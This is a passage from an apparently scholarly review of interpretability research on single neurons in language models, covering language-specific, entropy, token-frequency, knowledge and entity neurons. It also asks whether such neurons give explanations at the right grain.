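This neuron is better described as partly controlling the prediction of French words than as explaining it. Suppose the model continues a sentence with "maison". The neuron helps explain why the model predicted this word rather than "house", but it explains little about why the model predicted it rather than "voiture", another French noun, because the neuron is active either way. For the contrast with "house", the neuron has about the right grain on the input side, since it distinguishes French from other text and makes few irrelevant distinctions. But it leaves out the model's other evidence that the text is French, which is a lot of the evidence in the smallest model and nearly all of it in the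 largest. The loss also mixes the two contrasts, because it rises both when the model favours English words and when it favours the wrong French ones.

It is also hard to establish that the neuron is monosemantic, because a rare second feature might not show up in a sample. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, although titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen comparison tokens to affect the score.

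### What the German neuron does

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a similar neuron in more detail. This neuron, number 669 in layer 3 of the smallest Pythia model, distinguishes German from English parliamentary speeches with an F1 of 0.97. Fixing it at its average value on English text raised the model's loss on German by more than 10 percent.

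Quirke and colleagues measured the neuron's direct and indirect effects separately. For the direct effect, they ablated the neuron but restored the activations of all later layers from a normal run, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the output could change. For the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and gave the later layers the activations they had in the ablated run. Both effects were large. The neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens, and it also allows neurons in later layers to complete German phrases. These later neurons respond to the start of a phrase only if the German neuron has been active. On 189 three-token phrases, ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss. Quirke and colleagues selected these phrases because they depend on the neuron, so the result is not an estimate of the effect on German phrases in general.

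An explanation of one of these completions has to include both that the text is German and that the phrase has begun. A single neuron represents the first fact very well, but Quirke and colleagues note that these phrase features do not line up with the neuron axes, so the second has no neuron of its own. The best explanation therefore probably combines a neuron with a pattern across many neurons.

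They also found 229 neurons that, at some stage of training, distinguished German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85. Ablating most of these had no noticeable effect on the loss. Even neuron 669 had little effect at first. It reached an F1 of 0.9 by the 13th saved version of the model, but ablating it in the 20th raised the loss by only 0.4 percent, compared with more than 10 percent in the 100th. The model could already predict the phrases before those predictions came to depend on the neuron. So a neuron can track a feature closely and still explain little about the model's output.

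The model came to depend on the neuron even though this didn't improve its predictions. Quirke and colleagues suspect this happened because the neuron reduces interference by keeping English text from partly activating the neurons that recognise German phrases.

### Why French and not "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a broad, common property might get its own neuron, one of which is its importance. Detecting that a text is French helps the model predict almost every token in it, whereas detecting "social security" helps only where the phrase occurs, so errors from sharing a neuron would harm predictions more for French.

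The features also differ in kind. Two word pairs can't end at the same position in the text, and each is either present or absent, so they can fairly easily share neurons without confusion. Detecting French depends more on accumulating evidence, and the network may represent the result as a degree of confidence. Weak evidence for French would then be hard to distinguish from interference.

This second reason is incomplete, since a text is rarely in two languages at once either. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to several languages. That model had only 512 neurons, so space was probably scarcer. A feature's importance also seems to matter at least as much as its kind.

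Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) model the idea about importance in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They assume that the r-th most important feature has importance proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1, and that a feature gets its own neuron only if it is important enough. As a network grows, more features get their own neurons, but each new one is less important, so the number of these features grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

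They tested this with neurons that recur across independently trained models. A neuron counts as recurring if it and a neuron in another model are each other's closest match when both models read the same text. In language models from several families, including Pythia, with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of recurring neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many recurring ones, so their share falls by about 60 percent. The recurring neurons were also more selective in larger models, while the others remained mixed. Untrained networks showed no such growth.

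These results fit the idea that more features have their own neuron in larger models, while most neurons stay mixed. They don't prove it, because mixed neurons can also recur across networks.

Pythia's nonlinearity may also have made it easier for the model to learn a dedicated French neuron. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on several cognitive tasks and tried to damage one task while sparing another. Ablating chosen neurons worked in networks with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. In networks with tanh, which levels off at both ends, ablating neurons didn't work, but ablating directions across them did. Pythia's nonlinearity is closer to softplus than to tanh.

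### Depth and size

It makes sense that early layers detect word pairs and middle layers detect kinds of text, since a model has to assemble words before it can classify the text they belong to. But the location of language neurons seems to vary between models. *Language Arithmetics* (2025), which covers 21 languages in models such as Llama 3.1 8B, finds them concentrated in deeper layers, with related languages sharing some of them. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports that amplifying such neurons in Gemma 2 2B had the strongest effect in layer 19 of 26 and the weakest in layer 10.

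Features also differ in how they change with model size. In the Pythia models, some programming languages and facts about people could be detected well from a single neuron only in larger models. Parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number of neurons at every size. Some simple features, such as whether a token is in all capitals, were easier to read from one neuron in small models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough neurons to represent abbreviations, constants in code and words capitalized for emphasis separately. A neuron that explains why a small model treated a token as all capitals may therefore have no counterpart in a larger model, where each candidate neuron covers only some uses of capitals. Larger autoencoders raise the same problem when they split latents into narrower ones.

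### Sets of language neurons in larger models

Since ablating one neuron has so little effect in a large model, later studies ablate sets of neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selects neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by how little their activity in one language overlaps with their activity in six others. It then sets each neuron to its average value in the other languages. A neuron's value in Llama is the product of two terms, and the main experiments change only one of them, the gate.

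The method picked out a total of 2,972 neurons for the seven languages. Changing the English set raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, while the damage to other languages, averaged across the seven sets, was very small. As a control, the study changed randomly chosen neurons by equally large amounts, which had about 1 percent of the effect. Changing the French and Spanish sets also damaged the model's performance in those languages. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports similarly selective damage from zeroing language neurons.

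Even so, the sets control only part of what the model does in a language. On multiple-choice questions about a text, changing them removed 22 percent of the model's advantage over guessing in the target language. Changing the neurons specific to Chinese had almost no effect on Chinese, but changing a set of 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. These shared neurons are too coarse to explain why the model writes Chinese rather than Japanese, but they may explain why it writes either rather than French.

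Some of Llama's English neurons have positive average values on English text and others have negative ones, which the model's nonlinearity permits. The positive neurons worked best for switching the output from another language to English, with a success rate of 96 percent. For switching from English to another language, the positive neurons succeeded in only 15 percent of cases, while the negative neurons succeeded in 75 percent. Explaining why the output is in English rather than French may therefore call for different neurons than explaining why it is in French rather than English.

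A set of neurons can also look selective without being so. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) compared two ways of choosing language neurons in Llama 2 7B. Zeroing neurons chosen by how often they are active in a language barely changed test scores. Zeroing neurons chosen by their estimated contribution to the output lowered scores more, but in several languages. Zeroing the English set lowered the English score by 11.0 points and the Vietnamese score by 9.1. The tests differ between languages, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but Le and Li's description of the neurons as "language-selective but non-exclusive" seems to overstate how selective this set is.

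Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They also found language-selective neurons, but ablating them affected some languages more than others, and this asymmetry reversed when they chose the neurons by a different method. They also held single neurons that were highly selective for a concept, such as Paris, at a high value. This degraded the text without making the model write about the concept, whereas adding a direction to the residual stream did steer the model toward the concept.

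## Neurons that regulate the model's confidence

Unlike the searches for French and German neurons, which began with a chosen feature, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) began with the neurons. The researchers expected a neuron that reappears in independently trained models to be more likely to represent a single feature, so they compared copies of GPT-2 whose training differed only in its random starting point. A few of the neurons they found seem to control how confident the model is in its next token. These are the best candidates so far for an exception to the argument against explaining models by single neurons.

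### Neurons that recur across models

They correlated the activity of each neuron in one model with that of every neuron in four others, over 100 million tokens, and kept the best match in each. A search this large finds some high correlations by chance. They therefore repeated it after mixing the neurons of each layer with a random matrix, which removes whatever is special about the neuron axes. The excess correlation of neuron i is the average, over the other models m, of

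max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ′(i, j),

where ρ is the correlation with neuron j of model m and ρ′ is the correlation with the j-th mixture. They called a neuron universal if this average exceeded 0.5, while acknowledging that no threshold is principled.

By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium were universal, a little over 1 percent. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4 percent in GPT2-small. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on five GPT2-small models and found 5.7 percent late in training. The share was 11.3 percent with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4 percent with 0.6, so it depends heavily on the threshold, but universal neurons were a minority at every threshold tested.

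Most universal neurons have a fairly clear interpretation. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word. Of the 26 letters of the alphabet, 18 have a neuron that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token (for example, if it contains a comma), to the position in the text, to grammatical properties such as negation, or to topics such as medicine. In later layers, many universal neurons are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Some raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as years, and others lower them.

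Many of these neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the duplicates may form an ensemble whose errors partly cancel, or that they may all respond to one common feature while each also responds to different rare features. In the second case, universal neurons would still be polysemantic.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" concludes from the small number of universal neurons that the neuron is the wrong unit for most of what a network does. This assumes that good units recur across models, but one model could have a neuron that represents only one feature, while another model spreads that feature over many neurons.

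### How an entropy neuron works

One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium had unusually large weights but less effect on the differences between token scores than any other neuron in the model. Training penalises large weights, so if the neuron were useless, its weights should have shrunk. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at higher values, the model's predictions became more spread out, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. They named it an entropy neuron because it raises the entropy of the predictions.

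Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism. At the end of a transformer, a normalisation step rescales the residual stream, and a readout matrix turns the result into one score per token. Let x be the final state after subtracting its mean, σ(x) its standard deviation and u_t the readout vector for token t. Leaving out learned constants, the scores and probabilities are

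s_t = (u_t · x) / σ(x) and p_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

An entropy neuron affects them as follows.

1. The neuron adds a·v to x, where a is its activation and v is its output vector, which is long.
2. The vector v points in directions that the readout almost ignores, so u_t · x hardly changes for any token.
3. The addition still makes x longer, so σ(x) increases.
4. All the scores shrink by the same factor. The probabilities move closer together, but their order stays the same.

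Such directions are surprising because GPT-2 Small's readout matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores and could easily use all 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues decomposed the matrix into independent directions and ranked them by their effect on the scores. The effect dropped almost to zero around the 755th direction, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into the dozen or so that remain.

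To see the flattening in a small example, suppose only three tokens are possible and x has length 3. We can divide by the length instead of the standard deviation, because the two are proportional. The neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to x, in a direction the readout ignores, so the new length is √(9 + 16) = 5.

| Next token | u_t · x | Score, neuron off | Probability, neuron off | Score, neuron on | Probability, neuron on |
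|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 12 | 4 | 86.7% | 2.4 | 71.8% |
| cat | 6 | 2 | 11.7% | 1.2 | 21.6% |
| horse | 0 | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 6.5% |

The entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.08 bits, and "dog" remains the most likely token. If we turn the neuron on but keep dividing by 3, the scores stay at 4, 2 and 0, so the neuron has no effect.

### Ablations with the normalisation free and frozen

Stolfo and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 Small. They set a neuron to its average value and took the absolute change in loss as its total effect (TE). They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation's divisor fixed at its value from the normal run, which gives the direct effect (DE). The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is 1 − DE/TE.

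Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a large part of the effect, and for some of them nearly all of it. Similar neurons exist in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, though the strength varied. About 80 percent of the effect passed through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30 to 40 percent did in Pythia and Gemma.

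In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) support the mechanism with a different kind of experiment. They replaced every varying divisor in GPT-2 with a fixed number and trained the models a little further to adapt. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the altered model. Further training without the replacement also weakened these neurons, so it may explain some of the change, but only the models with fixed divisors lost the effect completely. The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 before. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons is only part of the reason.

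Large output weights are not a reliable sign of an entropy neuron, contrary to the original description. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found entropy neurons in several more models, including Llama-3-8B, where their output weights are smaller than those of other neurons.

### Token-frequency neurons

When a model has little to go on, a sensible fallback is to predict each token according to how common it is. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M does something like this, since its less confident predictions tend to be closer to the overall token frequencies. They then looked for neurons that move the prediction toward or away from these frequencies. If f_t is the frequency of token t, the relevant pattern of scores is

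ln f_t − (the average of ln f over all tokens),

which is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. A token-frequency neuron adds or subtracts a multiple of this pattern.

The test resembles the one for entropy neurons. It ablates a neuron, restores the part of the scores that follows the frequency pattern, and measures how much of the effect on the loss remains. For five selected neurons in Pythia 410M, restoring that part reduced the effect. For some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the pattern accounted for about 60 percent of the effect.

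One neuron in Pythia 410M moves the prediction closer to the token frequencies when it is more active, even though it lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings the prediction closer to the true frequencies.

Unlike an ideal entropy neuron, a token-frequency neuron can change which token ranks highest, because it adds more to some tokens' scores than to others. So it could help explain why a model chose a common word over a rare one, but not why it chose one of two equally common words over the other.

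### How sure is the model, and why this word?

Whether a single entropy neuron is the right grain depends on which of these questions we ask. The first is why the model's prediction is spread out rather than concentrated on one token. The best evidence comes from repeated text, which a model can usually continue with great confidence by copying. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. During the copy, neuron 2378 in the last layer became much more active. When they capped its activation at its average from the first half, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent. In ordinary text with short repeated phrases, the drop was up to 20 percent.

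The neuron works as a hedge, slightly worsening the model's confident predictions when they are right but preventing very large losses when they are wrong. An explanation of the model's confidence that cites this neuron therefore identifies something that makes a difference to that confidence. The explanation also includes little irrelevant detail, because almost any change in the neuron's value changes the entropy.

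But the explanation leaves out how far apart the scores were before the normalisation. If u_t · x for "dog" had been 30 rather than 12 in the example, the model would have given "dog" a probability of 99 percent even with the neuron on. The neuron's value explains the drop in the model's confidence, but it doesn't determine the level of that confidence.

The neuron doesn't explain why the model predicted "dog" rather than "cat", because "dog" is the most likely token whether the neuron is on or off. If the next token is instead sampled from the probabilities and turns out to be "cat", the neuron helps explain why the model produced something other than "dog", since it nearly doubled the probability of "cat". It still doesn't explain why the model produced "cat" rather than "horse", because it raised the probability of "horse" by an even larger factor.

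In real models, ablating entropy neurons can change which answer ranks highest. Tighidet and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and then asked them to complete the same sentence. Phi-1.5 answered "English", but after 12 entropy neurons were ablated, it copied "Japanese". Such switches were rare. Of the answers that agreed with what the model had learned in training, 0.4 percent changed to match the false statement, compared with 0.2 percent when random neurons were ablated. Of the answers that matched neither, 2.5 percent changed to match the false statement, compared with 0.3 percent for random neurons. Rescaling all the scores together can't change which one is highest, so these switches probably come from the small part of the neurons' output that the readout does convert into scores.

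A third question is why a chatbot is more or less confident than the model it was made from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the training that turns a model into a chatbot leaves its entropy neurons largely the same, with similar weights, and concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion seems premature because neurons with the same weights may still be active to different degrees, but no one has shown that entropy neurons do explain the difference.

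### Several neurons and one divisor

Entropy neurons regulate a model's confidence together, but their effects are unequal. Of the six in GPT-2 Small, neuron 2378 had by far the largest effect on repeated text. Neuron 2870 was strongly active only at the start of a repetition, when it is still unclear whether copying will work. Ablating two others slightly increased the entropy, so they had been making the model more confident. Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron in the second-to-last layer of GPT2-medium that writes in nearly the opposite direction to their entropy neuron and has the opposite effect. Later studies often ablate whole sets of entropy neurons. *INTRYGUE* (2026), for example, reports that ablating 30 of them consistently lowered the entropy of models' answers to questions, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect.

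An explanation that cites one of these neurons therefore leaves out the others, whereas the divisor σ(x) combines their effects in a single number. The experiment with frozen normalisation is close to Woodward's test of conditional irrelevance, because it shows how much the neurons still affect the output once the divisor is fixed. In GPT-2 Small, most of an entropy neuron's effect disappears, so the divisor is probably a more proportional explanation of the reduced confidence than any single neuron. In Pythia and Gemma, an explanation that cites only the divisor would omit most of the neurons' effect.

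*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) treats a model's reliance on token frequencies as the strength of one direction in the final state. In this account, token-frequency neurons increase or reduce that strength, but none of them represents it. The paper also reports that no single coordinate of the final state dominates the direction. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, so this result doesn't show how many feed-forward neurons contribute.

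Several neurons share this function, but that is less of a problem for single-neuron explanations here than it was for "social security". No single neuron identifies that phrase, whereas an entropy neuron flattens the prediction on its own, so it is one of several contributing causes.

### One effect and one meaning

Every neuron in the last layer has only one output vector, which it scales by its activation, so a simple effect of this kind does not make a neuron monosemantic. The neuron in the one-layer model that mixes citations with Korean works the same way. An entropy neuron differs in that one short description covers its effect on all tokens, whereas the mixed neuron promotes tokens suited to several kinds of text.

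It is less clear what activates these neurons. Stolfo and colleagues traced some of the activity of neuron 2378 to induction heads, attention units that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. During repetition, the neuron's average activation was about 9. It fell to about 4 when they disabled the main induction head by forcing it to attend only to the first token, but only to about 8 when they replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, which removes information about particular tokens. The neuron therefore seems to respond largely to a general signal that the text is repeating.

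It is harder to tell whether the neuron also responds to other causes of overconfidence. In one example from ordinary web text, the model had read "Mes" and confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. But the model may have been copying an earlier "Mesotherapy", which would make this another case of repetition. If the neuron does respond to other causes, one could still say that they all share a single feature, such as a risk of overconfidence. However, this describes the inputs by the neuron's effect, and testing it would require inputs where the model is overconfident but the text has nothing else in common.

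We don't know whether neuron 2378 is monosemantic if the term means responding to one feature of the input. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* instead defines the term relative to what is being explained. By that definition, the neuron can be monosemantic in an explanation of the model's confidence, because separating repetition from any other causes of the neuron's activity would not improve the explanation. That separation would matter in an explanation of why the neuron was active on a particular text, and the neuron could be too coarse a unit for that purpose.

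## Knowledge neurons and the recall of facts

Entropy neurons affect predictions whatever the text is about. An older claim is that particular neurons hold particular facts, for example that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT, an early transformer that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. If the claim is right, the argument against explaining models by single neurons has a very large class of exceptions.

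### Finding the neurons for a fact

Dai and colleagues wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an answer (Ireland, capital, Dublin) and gave BERT several sentences that express the fact but leave the answer blank. Let P(w) be the probability of the right answer when a researcher holds one neuron at the value w and the model computes everything else as usual. If w̄ is the neuron's normal value for that sentence, its attribution score is

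Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα,

where P′ is the slope of P. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. Its exact value is P(w̄) − P(0), the fall in probability when that neuron alone goes to zero. The score is therefore an ablation in another form.

They then chose the neurons for each fact as follows.

1. For each wording, keep the neurons that score more than 20 percent of the highest score.
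2. Of these, keep the neurons that more than 70 percent of the wordings have in common, which should remove neurons that respond to the syntax of one sentence.
3. Raise or lower the 70 percent in steps of five points until the facts of a relation have between two and five neurons on average.

They applied this method to 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with almost nine wordings per relation. It assigned each fact an average of 4.13 of BERT's 36,864 neurons, mostly in the top layers. But the method's last step forces this average to fall between two and five, so the figure is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact needs.

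Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two with different relations shared only 0.09. When Dai and colleagues chose the most active neurons instead, the averages were 2.85 and 1.92. The attribution method therefore finds neurons that are more specific to individual facts, but its cutoff also hides weaker sharing, since a neuron with 15 percent of the top score for another fact would not count as shared.

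### Suppressing, doubling and rewriting

Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. Doing the same to the most active neurons changed it by less than 2 percent. These are relative changes, so an answer with a probability of 0.60 would fall to 0.43 and might well remain the model's first choice. The fall is also expected, because the method selects neurons that lower the probability when set to zero.

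A test on sentences from the web is more independent. The neurons had an average activation of 0.49 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, with the answer masked, and 0.02 on sentences that mentioned only the subject. The two neurons for the Dublin fact were most active on sentences that call Dublin the capital, and much less active on sentences that mention Dublin and Ireland for some other reason. This result fits neurons for this specific fact and neurons for capital cities in general equally well.

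To replace one answer with another, Dai and colleagues changed each neuron's output vector v to

v − t + 8t′,

where t and t′ are the word vectors of the old and new answers. The model's answer changed in 48.5 percent of cases, and the new answer came first in 34.4 percent. The same edit to random neurons gave 4.7 percent and zero. However, the edit adds the new answer at eight times the strength of its word vector, so perhaps any neuron that is strongly active on the question would do. Random neurons are a weak control for this because many of them are probably barely active.

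"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" describes an attempt to erase whole relations, such as place of birth, by deleting the output vectors of the 20 neurons identified most often for the relation's facts. For four relations, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by between 37 and 141 percent on the erased relation and by between 1 and 10 percent on the others. This is good evidence that the neurons affect some relations much more than others, but it doesn't show that they distinguish between facts within a relation.

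### The same search for a rule of grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar instead of facts, using the agreement in number between words such as "those" and "horses". In BERT, the search found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which the search had not used. It also made "scattered" less likely, which is not grammatically plural but usually occurs with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

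Editing these neurons changed the probabilities of "this", "that", "these" and "those" by factors of roughly two to four, but the share of cases in which the model preferred the correct form fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. If the correct form starts out 100 times as likely as the wrong one, and an edit divides its probability by 2.5 and multiplies the wrong form's by 4, the correct form is still 10 times as likely. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended answer in 1.7 to 47.9 percent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

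If the method finds a handful of neurons for any regularity it is tested on, then finding them for facts is weak evidence that those neurons store facts. Finding neurons for grammar doesn't rule out neurons for facts, though.

### Reversed relations and synonyms

Niu and colleagues also tested whether an edit changes a fact or only one way of expressing it. They used ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that changes the weights of a feed-forward layer rather than a few chosen neurons, so the results are only indirect evidence about knowledge neurons. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada and "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

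| What the edit changed | What the test asked | Carried over in GPT-2 XL | Carried over in LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of a country | Which country the city is the capital of | 25% | 34% |
| The country a city is the capital of | What the country's capital is | 24% | 33% |
| A person's field of work | The person's occupation | 52% | 58% |

The edits succeeded in at least 96 percent of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

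The reversal test is rather strict. A model might store the step from Canada to Ottawa separately from the step from Ottawa to Canada, and the edited weights could then still explain how it gets from Canada to Ottawa. The failures with synonyms are a more serious problem, because an explanation that covers "toothache" but not "tooth pain" is too fine-grained if we want to know why the model recommends dentists for dental pain.

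*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests a reason for these failures. After edits with ROME and a related method called MEMIT, the model still encodes the original facts, and the edit only keeps the model from producing them. A sparse mask trained on a small set of edits could recover the original answers for other facts too. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the place the edit changed.

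### Influence, sufficiency and selectivity

Much of the dispute comes from treating three different results of an intervention as the same. A neuron influences an answer if changing the neuron changes the answer's probability. It is sufficient if setting it to some value produces the answer while the rest of the model runs as usual. It is selective if changing it affects nothing else.

Proportionality requires that the neuron influence the model's answer, because a neuron with no influence is not a cause. It also requires that the neuron's value be nearly sufficient for the answer. If the model could still say either "Dublin" or "Cork" given that value, an explanation that cites only this neuron omits something that makes a difference to the answer.

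Proportionality doesn't directly require selectivity, which is a matter of specificity. If a red target also attracted bees, its redness would explain Sophie's pecking just as well. But side effects can be a sign of disproportion. If suppressing the neurons for Dublin also disturbs the model's answer about the capital of Peru, these neurons are probably active for capitals in general, and then their activity doesn't explain why the model said "Dublin" and not "Lima".

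Some side effects are desirable. If an edit changes a person's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also stop naming Dublin as the city where the person studied. Yao and colleagues found that edits carried over to related facts like this about half the time, and to simple rephrasings about 90 percent of the time.

For BERT, the data clearly support influence. They give little support to sufficiency, since most edits failed to install the new answer even though each changed about four neurons. The evidence for selectivity is stronger between relations than within them.

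### Several routes to one fact

A weak effect from suppression could also mean that other neurons store the same fact. Chen, Cao and Chen (2024) call these "degenerate" knowledge neurons. Suppressing one set may barely change the answer, even though that set would be sufficient without the other. An explanation that cites only one set is too fine-grained, because the other would have had the same effect. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that the assumption that each fact has its own few neurons is too rigid and neglects the role of attention.

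Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found redundancy among the layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. When they asked for Angela Merkel's mother tongue, for example, they let the representation of her name pass through only some of the layers, and filled in the skipped layers with activity from the same question about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. Most facts needed more than one layer, and for most, at least two different sets of layers were each enough. So for most facts, no neuron handles retrieval alone, but a neuron could still perform one necessary step, or be part of a circuit like the one researchers have traced for US state capitals.

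In models that accept both images and text, the routes can also differ with the form of the question. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) reports that edits to a model's knowledge of an entity can fail when the question contains only the text or only the image.

### The last layer of GPT-2

Neurons that strongly influence the recall of a fact may play no part in storing it. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the attribution method to neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each scored in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the prompts had different answers. Balogh argues that these neurons adjust predictions that earlier parts of the model have formed, and that attention delivers the fact itself.

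Niu and colleagues' results support part of this. They searched the same model for neurons behind masculine pronouns such as "himself" and found five. Three of these (numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910 in the last layer) are among Balogh's eight. Neurons that matter for both reflexive pronouns and facts are too coarse to explain any one fact.

Balogh also set each prompt's 20 neurons to zero together, which raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. This is odd, because zeroing a neuron with a positive score on its own should lower that probability. Either the 20 neurons interact strongly, or the ranking included neurons with negative scores. The experiment also covers only one layer of a small model, so facts could still depend on neurons in earlier layers.

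Different ways of searching for a neuron can pick out different ones. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked units inside selected attention heads by how informative they were and, separately, by the effect of ablating them. The two rankings agreed on the responsible unit in only one of five models. These units are not feed-forward neurons, but the German neurons in Pythia showed the same gap between tracking a property and affecting the output.

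### Side effects on other facts

*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder latents for erasing private facts. Latents scored about 0.8 for erasure and about 0.7 for leaving other facts intact, while neurons scored about 0.65 and 0.2. Erasing a fact through neurons therefore did far more damage to other facts. Part of the gap may exist because erasure through latents required fewer changes.

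Editing a few neurons can work better than editing whole weight matrices. In an example from *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), changing a small number of carefully located neurons left a person's birthdate and birthplace intact, while ROME and MEMIT led to confused answers on unrelated prompts. The neuron edits worked less well when many were made. *SetKE* (2025) offers a possible reason. In GPT-2, facts that share elements also share knowledge neurons, and repeated edits to these neurons often overwrite one another.

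The side effects of an intervention are easy to miss. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a model after a ROME edit that targeted facts such as one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard test with yes-or-no questions showed almost no change, but in longer texts the edited model often described entertainers as political figures with ties to Albania or the Soviet Union. Although this edit changed weights, the same caution applies to interventions on neurons, where the survival of a few control facts is only weak evidence of selectivity.

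### One neuron for Barack Obama

The best recent evidence for single neurons concerns entities rather than facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, gave models phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised each activation to a value z, using unrelated prompts as the baseline, and ranked the neurons by

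S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

which is high for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to the name. They call the top neuron the entity cell. For 99 percent of 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, it was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

To test suppression, they multiplied the neuron's activation by a negative number. With a multiplier of −3, the score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. But reversing a neuron's sign pushes the model in the opposite direction instead of just removing the neuron's contribution, so the test gives strong evidence that the neuron has influence and weaker evidence that the model needs it.

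To test whether one cell is enough for recall, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average state of many entities, and then set the activation of one cell. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely tokens 63 percent of the time. When they set another entity's cell instead, this happened 2 percent of the time. Using several cells instead of one helped with only one more entity. The setup made success easier, since the researchers chose the best strength for each entity and allowed up to 200 times the cell's normal deviation from the average.

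An entity cell is a better candidate for the right grain of explanation than a knowledge neuron, but only for some questions. The Obama cell may explain why the model named Michelle rather than Melania as the spouse, but it can't explain why the model gave a spouse rather than a birthplace, because the cell is active whether the model is asked for Obama's spouse or his birthplace.

Some cells also fail to distinguish between entities. Madrid shares a cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues measured activity at that word, so these cells may partly detect the word. However, most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same cell, and the names for Paris in several languages also shared a cell.

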